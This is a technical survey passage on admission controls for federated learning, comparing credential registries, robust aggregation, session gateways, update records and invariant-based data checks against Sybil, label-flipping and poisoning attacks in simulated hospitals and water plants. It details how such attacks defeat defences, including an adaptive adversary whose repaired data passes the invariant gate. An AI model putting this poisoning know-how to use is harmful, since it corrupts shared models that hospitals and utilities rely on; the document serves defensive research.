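The experiments used MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one hospital system. The model used seven variables, such as age and number of diagnoses, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Of the 546,028 admissions, 2.16% ended in death. Tertulino and colleagues divided the admissions unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random splits, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and mortality ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

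Training lasted 50 rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined at round 10, so they made up between 17% and 60% of all participants. They used three strategies:

- Identical Sybils all submitted the same random numbers.
- Varied Sybils each added their own random noise to those numbers. If the noise has size $\sigma$ relative to the shared part, the expected cosine similarity between two Sybils is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. It is about 0.99 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.5 for $\sigma = 1$.
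- Label-flipping Sybils trained the model in the same way as honest hospitals, each on 5,000 real records, but with deaths and survivals swapped.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that scores below 0.5 tends to rank survivors as higher risk than patients who died. The table gives results for ten Sybils against ten hospitals unless it states another number. The robust rules had the advantage of being set to the true number of Sybils, as far as their formulas allow.

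| Defence | Identical Sybils | Varied Sybils ($\sigma = 1$) | Label-flipping Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464 (5 Sybils) | 0.892 |
| TBFL with averaging | 0.873 | 0.870 (15 Sybils) | 0.873 |

Without a defence, two identical Sybils reduced the AUC to 0.826 and five reduced it to 0.568. The robust rules worked well against five. With ten, the median rule selected the Sybils' values, and the resulting model gave every patient the same score. The identical Sybils sent random updates far larger than honest ones, and norm clipping kept the AUC at 0.880 against ten of them, but it fell to 0.435 against fifteen. Label-flipping Sybils sent updates of ordinary size, and ten of them reduced the AUC under norm clipping to 0.202.

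An attacker who knows the defence can choose a $\sigma$ that defeats it. Krum fails at $\sigma = 0$, because identical updates have no distance between them and therefore get the best score. At $\sigma = 0.1$ Krum recovers to 0.893, while the median is still at 0.500. FoolsGold works at both of these levels but fails at $\sigma = 1$, where the Sybils resemble one another less than the honest hospitals do, because the hospitals' updates all reflect the same clinical patterns. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of the honest hospitals, and by round 26 five Sybils have all the weight.

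TBFL rejected every Sybil in every round, and its AUC stayed within 0.01 of the result without an attack. Working software would reject them all, because none had a credential and the registry doesn't check what an update contains. The experiment therefore confirms that the software enforces the credential requirement, and it measures the damage this prevents, but it can't show how often a real issuer would be fooled into giving a Sybil a credential.

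The comparison may overstate how well the robust rules work, because all the Sybil attacks were designed to cause general damage and none optimised its updates against a particular rule. Tertulino and colleagues expect optimised or targeted attacks to do more harm to defences that depend on the updates' content, but to make no difference to the credential check.

### Hospitals with valid credentials

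The results were very different when the attackers were members. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest hospitals flip the labels in their own data from round 10, with no Sybils present, and ran each case three times with different random splits. When one hospital attacked, TBFL with plain averaging had a mean AUC of 0.746. Two runs were hardly affected, at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third fell to 0.480. When two hospitals attacked, the mean was 0.411, with individual runs at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204.

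Two bad hospitals out of ten could do so much harm because averaging gives each update weight in proportion to the hospital's number of records. In the split described above, the largest hospital had about 19% of all admissions, so the attackers didn't need to lie about how many records they had.

Replacing the average with the coordinate-wise median solved the problem in these tests. TBFL with the median scored 0.894 against one insider, and 0.893 against two insiders and against 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils. The credential check ties the number of participants to real hospitals, which preserves the honest majority that the median requires. Tertulino and colleagues recommend combining the credential check with the median by default, and using plain averaging only if every credentialed hospital is trustworthy.

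This is good evidence that the combination works, but only against fairly crude insiders. Nobody tested insiders who colluded, planted a backdoor or declared false sample sizes. Stealthy insiders like those in Al-Masri's tests could still defeat the median. Das and colleagues likewise claim only that iGRAIL gives partial protection against data poisoning and collusion.

### Attacks on the registry, delay and cost

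During training, the Sybils tried 385 times to authorise themselves and sent 15,785 digests to the registry. It accepted none of them. In separate tests of the signed-credential version, Tertulino and colleagues tried a forged credential, another participant's credential, an expired one, and an old one resubmitted after a revocation. They also swapped an update after its digest was on the ledger, and attributed an update to the wrong sender. All of these failed. They tried most of the credential attacks only once, but repeating them would add little because the contract applies the same rule every time. An untested type of attack would be a greater concern.

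Only three of the 31,500 digests that credentialed hospitals sent failed to reach the ledger, and each time the hospital missed that round. Tertulino and colleagues attribute the failures to temporary errors in a ledger node that was handling ten runs at once.

An attacker pays nothing for rejected attempts, because they fail before the ledger charges a fee. The registry therefore doesn't deter request flooding, and TBFL has no defence against it.

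Recording a digest on a local test ledger took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five seconds each hospital spent training per round. This excludes the time a public ledger needs to confirm a transaction. On a public Ethereum test network, confirmation took a median of 10.6 seconds, about twice as long as the training, so the hospitals would have to start the next round while they waited. On Arbitrum, a rollup that executes transactions separately and posts compressed data to the main ledger, confirmation took 1.2 seconds.

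Ethereum charges for computation and storage in units called gas. A digest costs 46,873 gas, so a round with ten hospitals costs 468,730. At a price of 20 billionths of an ether per unit and 3,000 US dollars per ether, that comes to

$$468{,}730 \times 20 \times 10^{-9} \times 3{,}000 \approx 28$$

dollars per round, or about 2,800 for 100 rounds. The same round costs about 14 cents on the rollup, not counting the fee for posting data to the main ledger. Costs rise in proportion to the number of participants, so a round with a thousand phones would cost about 2,800 dollars on Ethereum and 14 on the rollup. These figures depend heavily on prices. Under a new fee schedule that the Ethereum test network adopted in October 2026, the ten-hospital round would cost about 37 dollars instead of 28.

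### A gateway for each training session

A registry determines which organisations belong to a federation, but not what each person or machine at those organisations may do in a particular training run. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, propose a gateway that checks these permissions for every request, without a ledger.

Before a run, or session, the organisations agree on roles and limits. Once enough of them have approved, administrators at each organisation sign session capability tokens for its own members. A token contains:

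- the session's identifier
- the issuing organisation and the holder
- a fingerprint of the holder's public key
- the operations the holder may perform, such as fetching the model, submitting an update or evaluating the model
- an expiry time and, if needed, other limits, such as a range of rounds.

A token alone would work for anyone who stole it, so each request also needs a proof of possession, which is a new signature made with the holder's private key. The signature covers the requested operation, the session identifier, a unique request number, the time and a hash of the request's contents. Because of the hash, a signature made for one update cannot be used to submit a different one.

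The gateway then goes through the following steps:

1. It checks that the token has a valid signature from a participating organisation and has not expired.
2. It checks that the token permits this operation in this session, within any other limits.
3. It checks that the proof of possession comes from the key named in the token, belongs to this request and is recent.
4. It allows or refuses the request and writes a decision record.

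The decision record contains the operation, the session, the decision, a reason code, the time, and hashes of the token and the request. An auditor can use it to find out why the gateway admitted an update, even if an organisation has since changed its access settings. A refusal blocks only that request, and the session continues.

Fenoglio and Treleaven describe the checks in this order, but in their benchmark the gateway checked possession before permission. A request has to pass every check, so the order doesn't affect who gets in. It can affect the recorded reason for rejection when a request would fail more than one check.

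The prototype gateway runs on Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, and was tested on handwritten digits. It admitted valid requests to fetch the model and submit updates. It refused requests with a wrong or outdated proof, and a participant who tried to evaluate the model without permission. A full check took a median of 0.261 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, and the two signature checks accounted for about 0.22 milliseconds of that. The median is for one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine and excludes saving the record to disk. Even if a busy gateway took a hundred times as long, the delay would be small compared with local training.

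The gateway is fast partly because it keeps no state. It uses only the request and a list of the organisations' public keys, and doesn't look up whether a token has been revoked. This makes revocation harder than in TBFL. Fenoglio and Treleaven don't deal with revocation in the middle of a session, but suggest short-lived tokens to limit the damage from a stolen key. If tokens last an hour, a hospital expelled from the federation at noon could keep submitting until almost one o'clock. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this delay, but administrators have to issue them more often.

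A stateless check can also miss replays. If an attacker records a complete request and sends it again a few seconds later, the signature is valid and the timestamp is still recent. To detect the replay, the gateway has to store the numbers of requests it has already received. Fenoglio and Treleaven treat this record as optional, but it seems necessary for submitted updates, because without it the coordinator might count the same update twice.

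The decision records are ordinary files that the operator could alter, though Fenoglio and Treleaven note that a tamper-evident log could replace them. They also leave malicious updates to other defences. Each organisation registers its own members, so an organisation could register ten and send ten updates. If the coordinator gives weight to each token holder, an organisation can gain influence by registering more members, which is the Sybil problem within an organisation. Giving each organisation one fixed share of the weight would avoid this.

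### Admission in Flower and NVIDIA FLARE

Flower has two ways to authenticate participants, which it calls SuperNodes. According to its user guide *Authenticate SuperNodes*, the automatic mode needs no configuration, and the coordinator checks a signature on each request but lets any SuperNode connect. This prevents one participant from impersonating another, but an adversary can create any number of key pairs and join under all of them.

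In the second mode, the operator registers the public key of each permitted SuperNode, and the coordinator refuses all others. The operator has to turn this mode on and use encrypted connections. A removed SuperNode can return only with a new key pair. Each SuperNode signs a timestamp to identify itself. Unlike TBFL's digest or the gateway's proof of possession, that signature doesn't cover the update, so it can't be used later as evidence of what a participant sent.

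NVIDIA FLARE, another framework, gives the coordinator, the participants and the administrators certificates that establish their identities. NVIDIA FLARE's *Distributed Provisioning* sets out how a new hospital joins:

1. The hospital creates a private key and a certificate request on its own machine, and sends only the request.
2. The project administrator approves the request and returns a signed package with the hospital's certificate and the coordinator's address.
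3. The administrator sends the fingerprint of the project's root certificate through a separate trusted channel, such as a phone call.
4. The hospital compares fingerprints and assembles the software package with which it connects.

The private key never leaves the hospital. The software lets the hospital skip comparing fingerprints, but then the hospital can't be sure that the package came from the real administrator. The administrator approves the hospital's name, organisation, type and role, its certificate and the connection settings, but not custom components that the hospital adds when it assembles its package. A valid certificate is therefore no evidence of what code the hospital runs.

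FLARE also controls what users may do after they are admitted. According to NVIDIA FLARE's *Identity Security*, each organisation writes its own authorisation policy and enforces it on its own machines. When a user issues a command, the software first looks for a rule for that command and the user's role. If there is none, it looks for a rule for that category of command, and if that is missing too, it refuses the command, according to NVIDIA FLARE's *Federated Authorization*.

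 These policies mainly protect a hospital from other members' commands, and they don't help the coordinator decide whether to trust the hospital's updates.

### A ledger or a certificate list

Flower and FLARE manage without a ledger, which raises the question of why TBFL needs one. The same issuer could sign ordinary certificates, and the coordinator could accept connections only from their holders. Tertulino and colleagues concede that this would exclude Sybils just as well, and compare the two designs:

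| | Certificates checked by the coordinator | Registry on a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces admission | the coordinator's operator | every ledger node |
| Record of admissions | the operator's own logs | a tamper-evident record open to all members |
| Several coordinators | each keeps its own list | all share one record |
| Link between update and sender | needs a separate signed log | digests on the ledger |
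| Cost per round | negligible | ledger fees or running costs |
| Added delay | milliseconds | time to confirm a transaction |

The ledger is justified only if the hospitals do not trust one operator to control the logs. Such an operator could admit an unauthorised update, or drop a rival hospital's updates, without leaving a trace. With TBFL, any member can check which digests the registry admitted and who sent them.

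The ledger removes the need to trust the operator with admission, but TBFL still assumes that the coordinator combines exactly the admitted updates. The hospitals can't check this from the ledger, because a dishonest coordinator could leave the registry's record intact and average something else. To detect that, they would need a cryptographic proof of the calculation or trusted hardware, and TBFL includes neither.

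Tertulino and colleagues consider certificates the simpler and cheaper choice for a consortium with one operator that everyone trusts. Many hospital federations probably fit that description. If members want some protection against later disputes, the coordinator could also keep a signed log of digests and give each member a copy. The ledger is easier to justify when several coordinators share the work or when the members are competitors.

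### Trust in the issuer

All these systems depend on the issuer that approves new members, so critics can fairly object that credentials move the Sybil problem to the issuer. If a careless or corrupt issuer gives credentials to ten hospitals that don't exist, the fake hospitals can outvote nine real ones, and neither the registry nor the median will prevent it. An attacker who steals the issuer's signing key can issue the same fake credentials.

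Requiring credentials moves the point of attack to the issuer, which is easier to defend. Instead of just generating a key pair, an attacker has to deceive or corrupt an institution that examines licences, and has to do it again for each false identity. TBFL's ledger also makes authorisations traceable, so members can look for hospitals they have never heard of. That makes a bad issuer easier to catch, but only after it has issued the credentials.

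Using the median also adds some protection, because an attacker then needs more than a single false credential with a large declared sample size. The remaining risk depends on how carefully the issuer grants credentials, which none of these experiments measured.

### The loss of open participation

Requiring credentials also excludes honest participants who can't get them. Hospitals have licences that an issuer can check, but no authority licenses phones, and a federation of volunteers may have no natural issuer. Institutions that are excluded lose the benefits of joint training. In Tertulino and colleagues' tests without attacks, hospitals with few deaths gained the most from joining, because they had the fewest examples to learn from. In one split, three such hospitals improved their AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 over models they had trained alone.

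Open systems also have entry barriers. Some ledger-based federations admit everyone and then assign trust according to behaviour. Tertulino and colleagues point out that an honest newcomer to such a system starts with no reputation, while a patient adversary can build one up before attacking. By contrast, a credentialed hospital can take part fully from its first round.

Anonymity is harder to preserve. TBFL publishes the sender's address with every digest, so anyone who can read the ledger and knows a hospital's ledger address can see when that hospital took part. A zero-knowledge proof could let a participant show that it is on the list without revealing which entry is its own, but the scheme must also stop a member from submitting repeatedly under unlinkable names. Tertulino and colleagues released code for membership proofs but did not evaluate it. Their safeguard against reuse counts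 accepted submissions instead of training rounds, so it is unclear whether it would limit each member to one update per round.

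## Where an update came from and which model it is for

A hospital with a valid credential can still do harm by accident, and checking the sender's identity won't catch it. The hospital may have trained from last week's version of the shared model, or its software may have sent the same file twice after a dropped connection.

Suppose the shared model is a single number, currently 0, and the best value is 1. Two participants download it, and each correctly computes a change of +1. If both changes arrive in time, the coordinator averages them and the model moves to 1. If the second arrives after the coordinator has applied the first, adding it moves the model from 1 to 2, and the error is as large as it was at the start. This happens because a change of +1 is right only for a model at 0.

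Sending whole weights instead of a difference would avoid the overshoot here, because the late participant would submit 1, and the average of 1 and 1 is 1. But old weights lack whatever the other participants have contributed since, so averaging them in undoes part of that progress.

### A minimal update record

To notice a mismatch, the coordinator has to know which model the participant started from. The participant can state this in a short record that it sends with the update. Nine fields are enough to catch the common errors:

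| Field | What the participant enters | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | its identifier in the participant registry | an update credited to the wrong sender, or a second one from the same sender in a round |
| Round | the round for which it trained | late updates, and old ones resubmitted in a later round |
| Hash of the base model | a fingerprint of the model file it received | training from the wrong version, another project's model or a damaged download |
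| Parameter shapes | the name and dimensions of each block of weights | updates for a different architecture |
| Code version | the version of the training program | an outdated program, such as one that scales the data differently |
| Hash of the update | a fingerprint of the update file | damage or substitution after the participant made the record |
| Timestamp | the time of sending | old messages that an attacker has stored |
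| Nonce | a random number that it uses only once | an exact duplicate of a recent message |
| Signature | a signature over all the other fields | forged records and changes to any field |

The signature has to cover the whole record. If it covered only the update's hash, an attacker could resubmit an old signed update with a new round number. TBFL's ledger entries tie an update's hash to a sender, but checking the other fields catches errors that this link does not.

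The round number and the base model's hash are both needed, because either can stay the same when the other changes. If the coordinator discards round 40 and repeats it from a corrected model, two different models carry the number 40, and only the hash distinguishes them. Janardhan and colleagues' coordinator keeps the old model when no update in a round is eligible, so a model with the same hash is the base for two rounds, and only the round number shows that an update belongs to the earlier one.

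The timestamp also limits how many nonces the coordinator has to store. If the coordinator rejects any message more than an hour old, it only needs to keep the nonces from the past hour.

Because any change to a file changes its hash, a participant has to hash the model file exactly as it arrived, before its software converts the weights to another number format. Otherwise the coordinator would refuse an honest participant's update even if it was computed from the right model.

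The coordinator can verify much of the record itself by computing the update's hash, reading the shapes from the file and looking up which model it sent to that participant. It can't check whether the participant trained from that model or ran the recorded version of the code, so a dishonest participant can copy the expected values into those two fields.

### Late updates

The simplest policy is to refuse every late update, but this wastes the work of honest participants. A hospital with slow computers might miss every round, so its patients' data would never influence the model. Asynchronous federations instead accept updates whenever they arrive. *Reviving Stale Updates* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the coordinator changes the model as soon as any update arrives. Each change leaves everyone who is still training one version further behind. When updates come from versions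 far behind the current one, the model can oscillate or diverge.

Most methods measure lateness, or staleness, in versions:

$$\tau = t - s$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current version and $s$ is the number of the version the participant started from. *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links* (2026) notes that these methods typically count versions, not hours. A timestamp alone is not enough, because an update that took ten hours is still fresh if nobody else submitted anything in the meantime, while one that took ten seconds may be twenty versions behind in a busy federation. The coordinator should take $s$ from its own log of which model it sent to whom, because a participant could claim a recent version to get more weight for its update.

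There are several ways to contain stale updates. *FedQueue* (2026), a method for training across computing centres where jobs wait in a queue, limits $\tau$ by predicting the waiting time and controlling admission. Other methods give stale updates less weight. FedAsync, an early method, weights an update according to its staleness, according to *FedPSA* (2026), and the asynchronous design in Lo and colleagues' collection adds a late update to the next round with a weight that falls as the delay grows. FedBuff instead collects a fixed number of updates in a buffer before it changes the model.

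These policies behave differently in the one-number example. Suppose the best value is still 1, and ten participants all start from 0, compute +1 and submit one after another.

| Policy | Final value |
|---|---|
| Apply every update in full | 10 |
| Weight each update by $1/(1+\tau)$ | 2.93 |
| Use the same weights, but refuse updates with $\tau > 3$ | 2.08 |
| Average in buffers of five | 2 |
| Average in one buffer of ten | 1 |
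| Refuse every late update | 1 |

The discount helps a lot, but the overshoot still grows as more late updates arrive, so it makes sense to combine the discount with a limit. The buffer of five gives 2 because its second batch is one version late. The larger buffer gives the right result here, but the coordinator had to wait for all ten participants, and *Reviving Stale Updates* notes that large buffers slow training for this reason. A buffer also doesn't filter out harmful updates, so *AFBS* (2025) proposes removing them before aggregation.

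The example exaggerates the danger because it ends before anyone trains again. A participant who downloaded the model at 2 would send −1 and correct it, so an occasional late update probably does little lasting harm, but a steady stream of them causes trouble.

Counting versions is also a crude measure, because a single early round can change the model much more than ten rounds near the end of training. *FedPSA* criticises purely time-based measures and proposes one based on the sensitivity of the model's parameters. *Revisiting Gradient Staleness* (2026) evaluates measures of distance. A coordinator that keeps old versions can compute the distance between the participant's starting model and the current one without trusting the participant.

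### Adapters for a different base model

With large language models, participants often train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the model itself unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a matrix of weights $W$ in the base model, it learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and uses

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. The number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$, is the adapter's rank. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with personal adapters on phones, gives a sense of the saving. For Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, an adapter of rank 16 has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes.

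*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) describes the standard federated version, in which all participants share one frozen base model and send only $A$ and $B$. The coordinator doesn't receive the base model each participant used, so it needs another way to check whether they all used the same one.

Checking shapes catches obvious mismatches. *SeFoRA* (2026) notes that adapters of different ranks have matrices of incompatible dimensions. *Heirloom* considers an upgrade in which the phone's new model has fewer layers and a larger vocabulary than the old one, so the old adapter cannot be attached. But two releases of a model can have identical shapes, so an adapter for Llama 3, Meta's language model, can be loaded onto Llama 3.1 without an error.

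*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) tested 80 randomly chosen adapters from public collections. To pass, an adapter's configuration file had to name exactly the intended base model, and the total size of its change to the weights had to exceed a small threshold. Six of the 80 passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had a base-model mismatch. Public collections have no coordinator that hands out the model, so a federation should do much better, but the survey shows how easily people lose track of versions.

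Aharon and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a mismatched adapter costs a model. They added four adapters at full strength to Llama 3.1 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model alone solved 70.7%. Accuracy fell by 21.7 percentage points when the set included an adapter for Llama 3. When they replaced that adapter with one that had passed the audit, the fall was 9.2 points. The Llama 3 adapter's web page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3.

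The paper attributes the difference of about 12 points to the mismatch. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the replacement was a different adapter. The faulty adapter also changed the weights far more, with a total size of about 46 against 16.6 for the largest adapter that passed, so it might have done harm on its own base model too.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *ReLoRA*, because they kept the adapter fixed and changed only the base model. They trained an adapter on Llama 3.1, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, shop reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn. The weight shapes stayed the same throughout. On a test of general knowledge, the old adapter did worse on each of the four updated models than on its original base, though still better than no adapter. Of the four, it did best on the last, which had been trained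 the longest. For adapters too, the number of versions between the original base and the current one is a poor guide to how much performance is lost.

Adapters with identical shapes can still be mismatched in two other ways. First, their scaling can differ. Two of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues examined had rank 8 but scaling settings of 8 and 16. Under the usual formula, which divides the setting by the rank, the same matrices would change the model twice as much with the second setting. Second, the coordinator's averaging method may not suit the adapters. *RBLA+* (2026) points out that averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately is generally not the same as averaging the changes they produce. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one participant sends $B = 1$, $A = 1$ while another sends $B = -1$, $A = -1$. Each pair multiplies to a change of +1, but averaging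 the factors separately gives 0 for each and therefore no change. An adapter's record therefore needs to include the scaling factor, and the coordinator has to know which matrices participants trained and which they kept fixed.

The base model's name is weaker evidence than its hash. Someone can alter the files without changing the name, and the same weights can circulate under several names, in which case requiring an exact name match would exclude a compatible adapter. The participant can avoid both problems by hashing the base model's files.

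A refused adapter may still be usable after retraining or conversion. ReLoRA retrains it, starting from the old adapter and the change in the base model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts an adapter for use with a different model without any training data. Both methods produce a new file, which needs its own record and has to go through admission again. If participants use quite different architectures or tokenizers, *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) argues that weight sharing is no longer applicable. The coordinator can then keep a separate average for each base model, or combine something other than weights.

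### Linking each update to a model version

A coordinator can check the base model's hash only if it keeps the hashes of the models it has sent out. Lo and colleagues describe a fuller record, called a model co-versioning registry, that links every local update to the shared version it belongs to. In their example, a task with 100 devices and 100 rounds produces 10,000 local models and 100 shared ones. Without such a registry, it is hard to work out later which updates went into a particular version.

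For each version of the shared model, the registry must record the version's hash, the previous version, and the hash and weight of each admitted update. If investigators discover that a hospital's computers had been compromised since round 30, they can use these records to list the updates the hospital contributed. Every version after the hospital's first bad update is suspect, including those from rounds the hospital missed, because each version builds on the last.

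Lo and colleagues list storage as the drawback. If each of the 10,000 local models were a 35-megabyte adapter, keeping them all would take 350 gigabytes. Full copies of a model with 1.7 billion weights would take about 34 terabytes, while the hashes alone would take about 320 kilobytes. With hashes, an investigator can confirm that a file is the one the coordinator admitted, but can't re-examine an update that nobody kept. Stored updates are also a privacy risk because they may reveal something about the training data.

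Little evidence shows that registries like this help. Lo and colleagues did not find the design in any federated learning paper and took it from four general tools for tracking machine-learning models, including MLflow. The closest practical example they mention is at doc.ai, a medical research company, where a registry is meant to ensure that updates apply to the current shared model, not a deprecated one.

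An investigator also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the registry. In an append-only record, the operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones unnoticed. Marchioro, Velegrakis and colleagues (2025) designed one for research data in *Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science*, using a ledger that only approved institutions can join. Each entry is a timestamped statement about a file or an experiment. To correct a statement, an institution adds a new version, and the old one stays visible. They were still validating a prototype, and they designed it for scientific files in general, not model updates. IBM's Accountable FL FactSheet fits federated learning more closely. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues describe it as a framework in which the project owner, the data owners and the coordinator each log claims about their part of the training, alongside tamper-evident facts.

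Append-only storage preserves false statements as well as true ones. If a hospital enters the wrong code version, the ledger shows only that the hospital entered that version, and when.

### Accepting a file and admitting a site

Before training starts, a federation also has to decide which participants have suitable data and which programs will prepare it. *FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA FLARE that makes these two decisions separately. Language-model agents can only propose the data specification, the code that converts each site's records, and the training program. The coordinating software accepts a file after checking it, and admits a site after a check on that site's own data.

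FedReady attaches each acceptance to the hash of the file that passed the checks. If an agent then changes even one line of the program, the new version has a different hash and needs a new check. Each site compares the hashes again before it starts training. The software also ties every reply to a session, task, site and round, among other things, so a valid reply to one request can't count as a reply to another.

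A site may qualify for one task but not another. In a test with 39 simulated sites holding retinal images, one site had usable outlines of structures in the eye, but its diagnosis columns contained numbers without a key, so it could not join the glaucoma detection task, however good its conversion code was. Across four tasks, a first screening based on summaries produced 49 candidate pairings of a site with a task. Checks at the sites removed all 17 unsuitable pairings and kept the 32 suitable ones.

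All the sites ran on one machine with public data, and the researchers wrote the list of correct answers themselves. In a smaller test on the glaucoma task, they switched off the checks on what the labels mean. The system admitted no unsuitable sites but excluded one suitable site, and the researchers could not determine why. They ran this test only once, which is not enough to measure how much those checks contribute.

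FedReady assumes an honest host and doesn't guarantee that an accepted program is correct. It also doesn't evaluate the updates that sites send once training begins. A coordinator could tie its decisions on updates to their hashes in the same way, as TBFL does.

### Model signing

Signing a model is harder than signing one file, because a model usually consists of several. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool and a format for this, called OpenSSF Model Signing. According to OpenSSF's description of the format, the signer lists all the files, such as weights, configuration and vocabulary, with a hash for each, and then signs the whole list once. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

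The signer can use a key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, which ties signatures to an existing online identity. With Sigstore, the person checking the model specifies the expected signer and the identity provider that should confirm the signer's identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. A self-signed certificate helps only if the coordinator can find its key in the participant registry.

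The format suits adapters well because one signature can cover both the weights and the configuration file that names the base model, so nobody could swap the configuration unnoticed. But a signature would not have prevented the mismatch that Aharon and colleagues found. The adapter's maker published it with a configuration that named Llama 3, so the signature would have been valid.

The format lacks some fields that updates need, including a round number and a nonce. A signature on a published model should stay valid for years, but an update is good for only one round, and without these fields an old signed update would pass again. The format has an optional section for custom information, but OpenSSF describes support for it as still to come. Meanwhile, a federation could put the update record in a separate file and include that file in the signed list.

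Even a complete and correctly signed record proves only who sent the update and that nobody has altered it since. A hospital that has reversed the labels in its data can still fill in all nine fields truthfully.

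## Evidence about the data and code behind an update

To catch a hospital that reverses the labels in its training data, the coordinator needs evidence about what data the hospital used, which program it ran, or whether it did the calculation correctly. The hospital has to supply this evidence without revealing its records, because it joined the federation to avoid showing them to anyone.

### Proving something about hidden data

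A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about some hidden values is true without revealing the values. For training data it works roughly like this:

1. The participant computes a commitment to its data, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without disclosing it.
2. The participant and the coordinator agree on a statement about the data, such as "no patient is older than 120", and express it as a set of equations.
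3. The participant's computer generates a proof that the committed values satisfy the equations.
4. The coordinator checks the proof.

A participant whose data doesn't satisfy the equations has practically no chance of producing a valid proof. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), but generating one can take far longer than the computation it covers. Proving a simple statement about a few rows of data takes little computation, while proving one about a whole training run takes a great deal.

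### Conservation of water as an admission check

Nijsse and colleagues found a useful statement for water plants that requires little computation. In their federation, plants jointly train a model that learns normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when readings depart from them. A hostile plant can add readings from a cyberattack to its training data as if they were normal, so that the shared model later ignores that attack. But invented or altered readings often contradict one another because they violate the conservation of water.

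Take a tank with floor area $A$ and water level $L$. It holds a volume of $A L$, and since water hardly compresses, this volume changes only through the flows $Q$ in and out:

$$A \frac{dL}{dt} = \sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}}$$

Over an interval $\Delta t$ so short that the flows stay roughly constant, the level therefore changes by

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(\sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}}\right)$$

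Suppose a tank with a floor of two square metres takes in 0.7 litres per second and lets out 0.3. In five seconds, the interval that Nijsse and colleagues use, it gains two litres and the level rises by 1 mm. If a participant inflates only the flow readings, all by 30%, the reported flows would raise the level by 1.3 mm, while the level readings still show a rise of 1 mm.

Such a relation, which always holds in normal operation, is called an invariant. Real sensors are noisy and some pipes have no meter, so the software estimates each tank's equation from a recording of the plant when it was not under attack. It fits the level changes to the readings of all the flow meters, with a penalty that favours equations with few meters, and keeps an equation if it explains at least 60% of the variation. It also looks for simpler invariants that link a pump or valve to a flow meter. For example, a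 running pump passes about its usual flow, and a stopped one passes none. Nijsse and colleagues call this automatic search "mining".

Each invariant $j$ needs a tolerance. If $r_j$ is the difference between a reading and the value the invariant predicts, the tolerance is

$$\varepsilon_j = 1.5 \times Q_{0.999}(|r_j|)$$

where $Q_{0.999}$ is the value that 99.9% of the differences in honest data stay below. A row of readings fails if it breaks any invariant by more than its tolerance. The admission gate accepts a participant's batch if at most 1% of its rows fail.

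### Tests on three water systems

Nijsse and colleagues tested the gate on recordings from SWaT, a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, and WADI, a distribution network with 127 monitored channels, both built for security research. They also used BATADAL, a simulation of a city's water network. They split the normal recordings from SWaT and WADI into ten periods each and treated each period as a separate plant. Three of the ten plants in each set were hostile. The BATADAL federation had five participants, two of them hostile.

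The gate rejected none of the 25 honest shards (portions of data). In the worst one, 0.51% of rows failed, about half the limit. But each system's honest shards came from the same recording as its invariants, so the test can't show how often the gate would reject honest data from a plant with different equipment, or from the same plant after a pump has been replaced.

On SWaT, Nijsse and colleagues then ran eight attacks against seven aggregation rules. In four of them, the hostile plants altered their training data by replaying recorded cyberattacks, shifting the pump and valve states by five minutes relative to the other readings, shuffling those states, or making small, optimised changes to the sensor readings. The other four attacks altered only the update, for example by reversing its sign.

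Four of the seven rules admitted 73 to 100% of the updates trained on fabricated data. Two of the four, plain averaging and norm clipping, never refuse an update, so the admission rate is less informative than the drop in targeted recall, the share of readings from the chosen cyberattacks that set off the alarm. Under the data attacks, recall fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points with averaging, 4.2 to 6.2 with the median, and at most 2.0 with FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed on the coordinator's own clean data. Krum admitted no hostile update, but recall still fell by 9.2 points because Krum uses only one participant's update per round.

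In this test, the gate rejected every batch of altered data but admitted every participant that altered only its update. Changing the invariants could not prevent this, because the gate never examines the update. The aggregation rule is the only defence against these attacks, and with plain averaging, reversing the update's sign lowered recall by 7.1 points.

### An attacker who knows the invariants

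A more capable attacker can repair its data before submitting it. Nijsse and colleagues' adaptive adversary starts with a replayed cyberattack and changes the sensor readings just enough that fewer than 0.5% of the rows fail the gate's checks. Over 20 runs on SWaT, the gate admitted 38 of the 60 repaired batches.

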